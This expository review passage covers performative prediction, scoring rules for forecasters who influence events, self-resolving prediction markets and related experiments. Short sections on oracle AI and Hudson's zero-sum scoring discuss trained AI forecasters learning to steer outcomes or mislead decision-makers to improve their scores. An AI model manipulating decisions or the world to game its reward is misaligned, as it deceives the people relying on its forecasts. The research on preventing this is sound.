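The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The strong convexity *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges if this factor is below 1, meaning that the data react weakly enough to the model, given how strongly the model reacts to the data.

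For a single probability under the Brier score, *γ*/*β* is 1 and *ε* is the steepest slope of *f*. The crowdfunding example has a slope of 0.6, so retraining works. If the first forecast is 0.9, the next three are 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and later ones approach 0.5. But if *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the slope has size 1 and the condition fails. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct.

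A forecaster can reduce performative risk by fitting current conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by making conditions easier to predict, which they call steering. Suppose the campaign's forecaster switches from publishing 0.5 to publishing 1. If backers did not react, the expected score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.50, but their reaction improves it by 0.30, to 0.20. All of the gain comes from steering, and a forecaster who only retrains on past data would never discover it.

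Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey current methods in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and report that stable models are usually much easier to find than optimal ones. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal also requires knowing what data every other model would produce. Repeated small improvements are guaranteed to reach the optimum only if performative risk is convex, a much stronger assumption than stability needs.

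Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the optimal model as typically more desirable because its loss is lower. That makes sense for a company that wants to minimise its prediction errors. But someone who uses a probability to make a decision needs it to be true, and in the crowdfunding example only the stable forecast is true.

Another approach is to estimate the forecast's influence from past records. This is difficult because the same evidence affects both the forecast and the outcome. If a lending model always gives the same prediction for customers with the same finances, researchers may be unable to tell from the data whether a customer defaulted because of those finances or because of the interest rate based on the prediction.

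Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that a prediction's effect on the outcome can be estimated when, for example, predictions include some randomness or take only a few separate values. A bank that sorts customers into broad risk bands, for instance, can compare similar customers on either side of a boundary. All of these methods require a record of the original predictions alongside the outcomes.

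### Forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative

Retraining relies on outcomes responding gently to the forecast, which rules out many decisions based on thresholds. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly the outcomes respond. The proof assumes that forecasts affect the outcomes but not the information used to make the forecasts.

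The method makes forecasts over many rounds. Before each forecast, an algorithm weights its past errors by how similar those cases were to the present one, then searches for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After *n* rounds, the forecaster handles each new case by picking one of the *n* earlier forecasting rules at random. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, about as quickly as it could if forecasts did not influence outcomes.

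The random choice matters when no single forecast is correct. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. The forecaster can choose at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it. The errors then cancel on average, and no test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically can detect a problem. But someone who looked only at forecasts of exactly 0.5 would find that 51% of those events happened.

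These forecasts are calibrated but have almost no discrimination. Their expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0 or 1 would give a score of 0.01, because the outcome would follow the forecast 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should sometimes steer events as well as predict them. But this recommendation depends on measuring success by prediction error, and that measure would also favour announcing the bank run.

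*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples showing that accuracy can be a poor measure of a model's usefulness when people act on its forecasts. A hospital may use a model to predict which patients will soon return after discharge, so that staff can give them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay well and the model's warnings look wrong. Another model predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patients may die because of the prediction, which makes this model look more accurate than the first even though it is less useful to the hospital.

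Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found no settled view on whether forecasters should use their influence or try to cancel it out. They summarise the philosopher Khosrowi's argument that neither policy is satisfactory. If forecasters try to bring about good outcomes, their values may undermine the credibility of their forecasts. If they always cancel out their influence, they give up benefits such as extra care for patients.

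### Scoring forecasters who influence events

Oesterheld and colleagues find that a better scoring rule can elicit honest forecasts on yes-or-no questions, but only in theory. Given a limit on how steeply *f* can change, they construct proper scoring rules that keep the best report as close as desired to the event's true probability after publication.

These rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If *f* has several fixed points, such a rule also favours either the highest or the lowest, so it may still reward the forecaster for choosing a bank run.

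With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated Brier-scored forecasts of five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The average straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. The response functions were linear and artificial, so this figure shows that large errors are possible but not how common they are among real forecasters.

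They are concerned with oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that would answer questions about the future without pursuing goals of its own. Training one with a proper scoring rule, which seems a natural choice, would reward it for influencing the world through its answers. They suggest training methods that treat the outcome's current probability as fixed while adjusting the prediction, as repeated retraining does. The system would then have no incentive to choose between fixed points, although its starting point might still determine which one it reached.

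Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring only the error part of the Brier score, so that the forecaster gains nothing from making an event more predictable. If *n* similar questions receive the forecast *p* and a share *s* of them resolve YES, the penalty is

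(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in *s*. Suppose a forecaster publishes 100% for 100 similar crowdfunding campaigns and 80 succeed. The penalty is 0.04 − 0.0016, or about 0.038. If the forecaster publishes 50% and 50 succeed, the penalty is slightly below zero, so the honest forecast gets the lower penalty. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes after the same forecast, which are hard to get for events as rare as presidential elections, held once every four years.

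Forecasts conditional on a decision, like the pair of Covid-19 forecasts, can be manipulated in a different way. Suppose a company will choose between two launch plans, and plan A has a 50% chance of success while plan B has 25%. An honest forecaster leads the company to pick A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks B and the expected score improves to 0.19. The company never discovers the lie about A because it never tries A. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work, prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such manipulation in general.

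The company could sometimes pick a plan at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but it might then have to carry out a terrible plan. It could also pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen plan turned out. This requires the company to specify exactly how much it values each outcome, as do the bonuses for good outcomes that Shi and colleagues analysed.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition between forecasters can solve the problem. Each forecaster's final score is their own accuracy score minus the average of the others' accuracy scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. A more predictable plan raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. The company also agrees to judge each plan by its most favourable forecast.

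Suppose one forecaster dishonestly reports 20% for plan A while a rival honestly reports 50%. The company still picks A, and the dishonest forecaster does worse than the rival by an expected 0.09. If both report 20%, either can gain by switching to an honest 50%, because the company then picks A and the honest forecaster beats the other. If one forecaster dishonestly reports 60% for plan B, the company picks B, but a rival who honestly reports 25% gains at the dishonest forecaster's expense.

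Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring, and only zero-sum scoring, ensures that in every equilibrium the company chooses its preferred plan and receives honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the rejected plans may still be wrong, within limits. In experiments with a simple artificial environment, models trained with zero-sum scoring did not learn to manipulate decisions. The same training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive to manipulate did.

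Like Oesterheld and colleagues, Hudson has powerful AI systems in mind, including future language models that advise people on decisions. The main proof assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for human experts. It also assumes they care only about their scores. A forecaster who had bet heavily on plan B, or whose job depended on it, might still claim a 60% chance for B and accept the expected loss of 0.12.

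### Market prices as focal points

Competition also affects how strongly a forecast can influence an event. Morgenstern noted that a single dominant forecast would have a different effect from several competing ones. *Performative Power* (2022) develops this idea into a measure. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause among its users by changing its predictions or algorithms. In a simple model of competition, this power is greatest for a monopoly. It falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, so neither firm can make its predictions more accurate by changing what people do.

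In a prediction market, many traders together influence the published forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little effect on the price, the market settles near a fixed point. Such a trader treats the event's current probability as given and trades toward it. In the crowdfunding market, traders sell when the price of success is 0.70, because the campaign's chance is then 0.62, and buy when the price is 0.30, because the chance is then 0.38. Both the selling and the buying move the price toward 0.50.

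A trader who can set the final price has a different incentive, because moving the price away from its correct value can be profitable. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 is enough to raise the campaign's chance to 0.68, and it earns an expected profit of about 0.026*b*, where *b* is the market's liquidity. Leaving the price at 0.50, the correct value, would earn nothing.

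The existence of several fixed points also weakens the usual argument that other traders will correct price manipulation. In a market on the bank run, suppose someone pushes the price from 0.10 to 0.65 and depositors react before anyone can reverse it. The manipulator has now raised the actual chance of a run to 66%, so other traders have reason to buy, and their orders move the price toward 0.90.

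How often a price has this much influence is an empirical question. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction market prices can coordinate people because everyone sees the same number and knows that others see it too. Economists call this kind of shared reference point a focal point. For example, donors may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving until a falling price convinces them that other donors will stop. Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when the price is public, credible and persistent, and when people are unsure what others will do.

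The argument is clearest for people who need to coordinate, such as donors, party officials and journalists. Nechepurenko says that voters respond much less, and cites research by Rothschild and Malhotra that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the Polymarket price of Biden leaving the race reportedly rose from about 19% to 50% within a day. Donors and party officials could see both the price and the debate, so the timing does not show that the price affected their decisions.

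Nechepurenko proposes an index to separate influential price movements from passing ones. It is higher when a movement persists, most trading goes in one direction, and no small group of traders dominates. Trump's price on Polymarket rose about 11 percentage points after the debate and about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July. Four hours later, only 2 points of the rise after the debate remained, while the rise after the assassination attempt had lasted. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

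These figures are rough estimates, because Nechepurenko had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was and judged its balance qualitatively. The index also predicts influence without measuring how anyone responded to the price. A price may persist because it correctly reflects the news, in which case people might have behaved the same way without the market.

Even if people do follow market prices, they may not follow the most accurate ones. In Clinton and Huang's comparison of forecasts for the 2024 US elections, which Nechepurenko cites, the most visible platform had the most traders and was the least accurate.

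## The theory of markets that resolve themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to a later forecast in the same market, so the forecasters also decide what counts as the answer. By contrast, when a market price helps to cause a bank run, traders' payouts still depend on what the depositors do. Designers deliberately let forecasters resolve the market when a question has no better resolver.

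### Questions that nobody can check

Suppose the supervisor gave the thesis student an extension, the student finished, and the department wants to know whether the student would have finished without it. Nobody will ever be able to look up the answer. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) gives a weightier example of a counterfactual question, whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US presidential election without Russian interference. An exchange can sell contracts on what will happen if a condition is met and refund everyone if it isn't, but traders who already know the condition is false have no reason to care about the price, because they know they will get their money back.

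Questions about the distant future will eventually have an answer, but traders may not wait for it, because their attention fades and money tied up for decades could earn a return elsewhere. One proposed remedy is to settle the contracts early, using the price in a separate market open only to experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this requires knowing who the experts are, and that an organisation that knows this needs a market less.

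*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) adds questions that depend on judgement or hidden causes, such as whether a social media post is misinformation or whether a policy caused a later improvement.

### Paying on the closing price

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed self-resolving markets in his book *Predictocracy* (2007). In the simplest form, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams describe, the operator closes the market at a time traders don't know in advance, and each share pays the closing price. If the market closes at 0.62, a YES share pays 0.62.

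The worry is that any price can then be self-fulfilling. The payout is the closing price, so every price is a fixed-point forecast of the payout. A trader who is sure that the student would have failed without the extension gains nothing from this knowledge if the market will close at 0.90. Traders profit by guessing where others will leave the price, and those others are guessing too. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which judges try to predict average opinion rather than pick the prettiest face.

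Abramowicz replies, in an argument that Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams develop, that people who need to coordinate look for something they can all see. In their view the only such thing is the question itself, so traders will come to take it at face value and bet as they would in an ordinary market. Whoever first works out where the others will settle also earns the most, which gives traders a reason to research the question early. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point out that stock markets never reveal a "correct" price either, yet people usually trade on companies' actual prospects.

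This is plausible for a quiet market in which nobody has a motive to interfere. But traders can see the current price as well as the question, and they could coordinate on the price. The comparison with shares is also weaker than it looks, because a shareholder owns a claim on a company's profits. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes a market that resolves to its own price as a bubble without a fundamental value.

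A determined trader is a bigger problem. Bayesian Investor's *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008), a review of the book, calls the proposal "bizarre" and says its openness to manipulation is probably a fatal flaw. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose an automated market maker uses the logarithmic rule with *b* = 100 and the price is 0.50. A trader who buys YES until the price reaches 0.90 gets 219.7 shares for 160.9, or about 0.73 each. If the market then closes, each share pays the final price of 0.90 and the trader makes 36.8. In an ordinary market on an event with a 50% chance, the same purchase would lose an average of 51.1. Pushing the price down to 0.10 would be just as profitable, so whoever trades last gains from moving the price in either direction. A secret closing time makes it harder to trade last, but it gives other traders no reason to correct a wrong price.

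Even a small chance of an outside check changes the theory. *Modeling idea markets* examines markets in which the operator learns the true value only with some probability, so traders care about both the truth and each other's opinions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will discover the real answer, and otherwise shares pay the closing price. If traders agree that the chance of YES is 70%, then 0.70 is the only price that equals what they expect a share to pay. However, the incentive to move the price toward 0.70 is weak, because a trader who expects the market to close at 0.30 values a share at only 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.32.

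### Using other people's reports as the answer

A separate line of research studies schemes that pay people based on how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest scheme pays for agreement, which encourages people to hide what they know. Suppose a question starts at 50% and each person has a private signal that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Someone whose signal is YES believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is YES. But the chance that another person's signal is also YES is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If that other person honestly reports 70% or 30%, their report will average 53.2%. Someone with a YES signal who is paid for being close to that report should therefore report about 53% instead of 70%.

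Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects for this. People report only their signals, and the operator uses each signal to forecast a randomly chosen peer's report. Here a YES signal implies a 58% chance that the peer will report YES, and a NO signal implies a 42% chance. The operator then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the peer's actual report, so someone who lies about their signal gets a worse forecast and a lower expected score.

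Peer prediction works only if the peer is honest as well. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is one equilibrium among many and that uninformative equilibria can reward participants at least as well. The paper's attempt to use peer prediction for honest grading failed for a simpler reason: the statistic used to score each grader did not depend on what the grader had seen, so it could not reward honesty.

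According to Overcoming Bias' *Deliberation in Prediction Markets*, Abramowicz had also modelled forecasters who act in sequence. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and earns more the closer their own forecast is to the next one, and the sequence ends with an observed truth. Srinivasan and colleagues remove the observed truth and change which forecasters are compared with each other.

### Payment by a much later forecaster

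Their market works as follows:

1. The operator posts a starting probability, such as 0.50.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier report, has a private signal, and reports a new probability once.
3. After each report, a random draw closes the market with probability *α*.
4. The final report, *r*, stands in for the answer.
5. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee. The operator pays everyone before them according to *r*.

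A trader who moves the probability from *q*_old to *q*_new receives

*r* × ln(*q*_new/*q*_old) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*_new)/(1 − *q*_old))

multiplied by the liquidity *b*, which is 1 in the examples that follow. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with a probability where the outcome would normally go. If *r* were exactly 1 or 0, the payment would be the same as in an ordinary market.

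Suppose a trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If the final report, *r*, is 0.8, the trader earns 0.8 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.167. If *r* is 0.5, the trader loses about 0.087. The trader breaks even when *r* is about 0.60. If *r* is 0.8, the trader would have earned more by reporting 0.8 and less by reporting 0.9, so the best report is the value the trader expects *r* to have on average.

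The operator could run the same scheme by selling shares that pay *r*. This would look like the closing-price market, except that the operator compares each trader only with somebody at least *k* reports later. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls "market" a misnomer and classes the scheme as sequential peer prediction.

### Why the later traders matter

Honest reporting is a trader's best strategy only if they expect the final report to equal their own belief on average. This condition can fail when a trader is able to mislead the final trader. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 0.50 and the first trader's signal justifies either 0.49 or 0.99. A second trader, who has almost no information, makes the final report. A first trader whose signal justifies 0.49 earns almost nothing by reporting it, but earns about 0.64 by reporting 0.99,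 because the second trader believes the false report and also reports about 0.99.

Hiding reports from the final trader stops this, but the other traders then hedge toward the starting probability, as they do when paid for agreeing with a peer. If each signal is right 70% of the time and the starting probability is 0.50, a trader who believes the probability is 0.70 should report 0.532 when the final trader has one signal. The best report rises to about 0.65 when the final trader has combined ten signals, and to about 0.68 with twenty.

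More information in the final trader's hands therefore reduces both temptations. A false report is only one piece of evidence among many, and a well-informed final trader will on average be close to the truth as the earlier trader sees it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a trader's belief and the final report they expect is at most

¼ × ((1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)) × (1 − *δ*)^*k*

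Here *k* is the number of later signals, and *η* is the lowest probability of any signal given the true answer, which is 0.3 when signals are 70% accurate. The factor 1 − *δ* measures how similar the signals are when the answer is YES and when it is NO. It is 1 if signals are worthless and 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917, if they are 70% accurate. At that accuracy, the limit is therefore 0.476 × 0.917^*k*, which falls below one percentage point when *k* reaches 45.

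| Accuracy of each signal | Later traders needed to keep the gap under one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 55% | 461 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 90% | 11 |

These numbers come from an upper limit, so fewer traders may often be enough. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that honesty can be strictly the best strategy. If signals are discrete, such as YES or NO, even the smallest believable lie changes the report by a fixed amount, and no such lie is profitable if enough signals come later.

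The random ending prevents traders from exploiting their position, since a trader who knew they were last could report anything. To score about 50 traders with *k* = 45, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula sets *α* at 1/95, so the market lasts 95 reports on average and each trader has a 1 in 95 chance of supplying the answer. A trader receives only the flat fee if the market closes within 45 reports, counting their own, which has a probability of 1 − (94/95)^45, or about 38%. There is the same chance that the market closes within its first 45 reports, in which case the operator pays everyone a flat fee and scores nobody.

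### What the proof assumes

The table shows how much the scheme depends on good information. The traders' signals must also be independent in the sense that, once the true answer is known, one trader's signal does not help predict another's. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the standard guarantee of honesty in ordinary prediction markets needs the same condition. But 45 independent signals of 70% accuracy would nearly settle a question, since the majority would be right about 99.8% of the time. On the Clinton counterfactual, most traders will have read the same few analyses. If those analyses share a mistake, the final trader will probably repeat it, and the market will reward whoever adopted it first. In an ordinary market, the outcome would eventually expose the mistake.

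Traders must also share a prior, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, consider two groups that start from different views and dismiss each other's reports as noise. Suppose one group will settle on 0.9 and the other on 0.1, and the final trader is equally likely to come from either. Everyone then expects the final report to average 0.5, so that is the most profitable report, even though nobody believes it. They conclude that the market is not generally honest when priors differ. They suggest resolving it only if the last *k* prices are close together, which would leave the most disputed questions unresolved.

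The proof assumes that each person reports only once. Brown and McCormick point out that a site that does not verify identities can count the last *k* trades but not the last *k* traders. One person might make many of those trades, and the 45 later reports would then contain far fewer than 45 independent signals.

The theory assumes that traders care only about their payment from the market. This excludes a supervisor who wants the record to show that an extension was necessary, and a company whose product is the subject of the question. The restriction is severe because the people best informed about an uncheckable question often have a reputation, a budget or a political cause that depends on the answer.

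Traders also need enough reward to justify the effort of reporting honestly. The payments to scored traders largely cancel out as each trader corrects the last, and from a starting price of 0.50 they add up to at most 0.69*b*. Split among 50 traders, that is about 0.014*b* each. An operator can raise *b* to increase the payments, but Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of gathering information out of their model and list it as future work.

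### Repeating a number and other ways to agree

Even if all these assumptions hold, honesty is best only for a trader who expects later traders to be honest. If everyone expects the final report to be 0.60 regardless of the evidence, reporting 0.60 is best. Srinivasan and colleagues cannot rule out this equilibrium, but they make it unattractive. Traders who repeat the previous number receive nothing because they haven't improved on it. Only the first trader is paid, for moving the starting probability to the agreed number. Since honest reporting pays something on average, a group that could choose its equilibrium should prefer honesty. But with only 0.014*b* at stake, a trader who finds the research tedious might prefer to repeat the agreed number.

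Traders could also swap the meanings of YES and NO and report honestly under the reversed labels. The payments would be the same, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider the coordination this requires extremely unlikely.

A more expensive equilibrium appears if the operator, to pay traders sooner, compares each report with the one made a fixed, even number of places later. Traders can then alternate between reporting 0 and 1, so that each reverses the previous report and matches the later one, which earns an infinite payment. Even if the operator limited reports to between 0.01 and 0.99, every trader would earn about 4.5*b*. Comparing every report with the same final one removes this equilibrium and limits the operator's loss.

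People with an outside motive may manipulate the market without any such agreement. If *M* of the *N* traders are manipulators and the market closes at random, the chance that one of them makes the final report is roughly *M*/*N*, or about 5% for five manipulators among 95 traders. The random close improves on the closing-price market, where one rich trader might hold the price wherever they liked. It also means that attracting more honest traders makes manipulation harder.

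The estimate fails if manipulators can multiply or choose when to report. If each of the five manipulators opens ten accounts, they make 50 of 140 reports and their chance rises to 36%. The estimate also leaves out the effect of false reports on honest traders. Suppose the true answer is NO, honest signals are 70% accurate, and every manipulator pretends to have a YES signal. On average it takes two and a half honest reports to cancel one false one, so if more than about 29% of reports are false, honest traders who take every report at face value will drift toward YES. If 40% of traders are manipulators, the head count gives a 40% chance of a corrupted answer, but in a long market even an honest final trader would usually report a high probability of YES. Traders who suspected manipulation would discount the honest reports along with the false ones.

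### Paying arbiters who may hold bets

Freeman and colleagues keep the forecasters and resolvers partly separate. After trading closes, a small group of arbiters vote YES or NO, and each share pays the fraction of arbiters who voted YES. They developed this design in response to cryptocurrency-based markets such as Augur, where users also vote on outcomes. The design requires an event that people can observe, even if they disagree about it, so it suits "Did the candidate lie in the debate?" better than a counterfactual question.

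The fractional payout limits one arbiter's influence on the value of a share. Under a majority vote, a single arbiter sometimes decides whether shares pay 1 or 0, but with ten arbiters and a fractional payout, one vote changes each share's value by only 0.10. An arbiter with 100 YES shares still gains 10 by voting YES dishonestly, so the reward for voting honestly must be larger than that.

This reward comes from a form of peer prediction. The operator pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their votes match. Suppose an arbiter expects a peer to agree with probability 0.8, whether they saw a YES or a NO. If a match pays 16.7, an honest arbiter expects to earn 13.3 and a dishonest one 3.3. The difference of 10 is just enough to cancel the gain from the shares. When one answer is more common, the operator pays less for matching on it, so that arbiters lose the same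 amount by lying whichever answer they saw.

Adding arbiters does not reduce the total payment needed to keep them honest. Doubling their number halves each one's influence, and therefore the payment each one needs, but there are twice as many to pay. The total depends on how many shares one arbiter might hold and how clear the question is. Trading fees cover this total. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee below 5% is enough for a clear question if no arbiter accounts for more than 2% of the money traded. That calculation assumes each person can trade only once. If people can trade repeatedly and buy at the lowest possible price each time, a fee of that size is enough only if no arbiter accounts for more than about 0.1% of the money.

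The arbiters vote on something they have seen, so this design is tied more firmly to the event than a chain of forecasts is. But its bad equilibria are more tempting. If all the arbiters always vote YES, they are certain to match, and each receives 16.7, more than the 13.3 that honest arbiters expect. In Srinivasan and colleagues' market, repeating the same answer pays nothing.

### Resolving on evidence

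Several papers from 2026 look for a firmer basis than opinion for settling questions that nobody can check. Brown and McCormick need one for a system in which people bet on linked claims and on whether one claim is relevant to another, since nobody can look up relevance. They consider Srinivasan and colleagues' market their most promising lead, though they have doubts about its assumptions. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market for scientific questions in which gains and losses depend only on the information that experts supply. It observes that a market's price is almost guaranteed to match the experts' opinion if they all share the same probability and know that they do. The market therefore also rewards experts for explaining their beliefs, so that they all have the same information.

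*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes markets that are resolved using evidence traders submit. Its main example is a market on which language model is best at a task. Traders can bet, submit test questions as evidence, or do both. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, the operator counts how many each model answered correctly and draws the winner at random, giving models with more correct answers a higher chance of winning.

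Accepted evidence lowers the market's liquidity parameter, and the payment formula rewards whoever supplied the evidence for this reduction. The reward is proportional to the market's uncertainty. If a submission lowers the parameter from 100 to 95 and the trader leaves the price alone, the expected reward is about 3.5 at a price of 0.50 and about 1.0 at 0.95.

The draw is random because traders might withhold questions that their favourite model would get wrong. A setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If one trader holds 10 of the 100 questions that will decide between two models, Hossain and colleagues' limit implies that, at a temperature of 1, withholding questions can change either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. But at that temperature, a model that answers 80 questions correctly beats one that answers 40 only about 60% of the time. At a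 temperature of 0.1, the better model wins 98% of the time, but the limit on the trader's influence rises to 50 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and read the answer from the collected questions. That works if traders have submitted all their questions, but the market price is still a forecast of the random draw.

Someone also has to reject fabricated or irrelevant evidence. Hossain and colleagues decided against using peer prediction for this because the reviewers could also be traders. A reviewer with an existing bet would approve only evidence that supported that bet, and one who planned to trade later would reject everything, since accepted evidence uses up liquidity. They propose a language model as the judge instead. Traders can challenge its rulings by staking money and writing a counter-argument, and they lose the stake if the model does not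 change its ruling. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model a central point of failure.

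## Experiments on self-resolution, price manipulation and published forecasts

In July 2017, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested whether people in a self-resolving market would bet on the question or just try to guess the closing price, which theory alone cannot settle. Their six participants were four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne.

### Guessing the contents of an urn

In each of the experiment's ten rounds, participants bet on the proportion of black balls in a virtual urn. The experimenters divided them at random into two markets of three people, which used the same urn and the same market scoring rule. Participants learned the colour of a ball drawn from the urn at one-minute intervals, for a total of five draws. The ordinary market then paid according to the true proportion of black balls, and the self-resolving market paid according to its own closing price.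 Everyone knew which kind of market they were in.

Each participant started with £10 and gained or lost £1 for every 100 points won or lost in the markets. To stop anyone from profiting by trading last, the experimenters closed each market at a random moment between one and two minutes after the final draw, and told nobody about this interval.

| Round | True share of black balls | Ordinary market's closing price | Self-resolving market's closing price |
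|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21.5% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 22% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 39% | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| 7 | 66% | 88.2% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 75% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| 9 | 28% | 72.3% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The mean squared error of the closing prices was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones, but round 9 accounts for about 95% of the gap. Without that round the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market was also closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds, although the difference in round 8 was tiny. Its price in round 9 was almost exactly the proportion of white balls, so the traders may have mixed up the colours, but with only three traders the match could easily be chance.

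Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that ten pairs of markets are too few to detect a difference between the two designs. They present the experiment as showing that self-resolving markets *can* behave like ordinary ones, which is fair. Two days after the experiment, they phoned the participants, and four of the six clearly understood how the payments differed. One of the four said they couldn't see what to do except bet on the draws and assume that others were doing the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had predicted this behaviour.

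However, the instructions may have encouraged it, because they described the price to traders in the self-resolving markets as "the market's judgment on the probability that a black ball would be drawn". The same six people also moved between the two kinds of market and may have carried their habits from one to the other.

More importantly, no trader had a reason to want a particular price beyond profiting from trades, and the experimenters paid nobody to manipulate it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suspect that even a slight sign of manipulation might destroy the convention of taking the question at face value. Their result therefore applies to the easiest case, in which traders receive fresh evidence and have no outside interest in the price.

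*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a larger market that sometimes comes up in this debate. Traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and the market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on the real results when they placed their bets, so their accuracy is not evidence of how people bet when they know that the final price will determine their payment.

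Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed, which uses a much later trader's report in place of the true answer. It therefore seems untested whether people in such a market report honestly or just repeat the previous number. The closest evidence comes from simpler schemes that also pay forecasters according to other people's forecasts.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

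Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a scheme that pays forecasters for predicting what a separate group of good forecasters will say. They recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and asked for forecasts of ten quantities on 30 June 2021, about four weeks ahead. The questions covered Covid-19 cases, the weather, share prices and similar topics. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, whom the experimenters had randomly assigned to three groups:

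- In the outcome group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to what happened.
- In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of an expert panel.
- In the control group, five people won $100 in a lottery, however they had forecast.

The panel had 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in an earlier US government forecasting tournament. The results below are median errors relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. Each participant gave a best guess for every quantity and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were.

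| Group | Error of best guesses | Error of all five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as payment on outcomes on best guesses (p = 0.40), the main measure Karger and colleagues had chosen in advance. On all five numbers, it did slightly worse (p = 0.03), improving on the control group by about two-thirds as much as payment on outcomes did. The two paid groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

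This is good evidence that a sponsor can motivate forecasters by scoring them against a panel's forecasts instead of the real outcome. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so participants were predicting people who had an incentive to be accurate. A panel would not have that incentive on a question that nobody can ever check.

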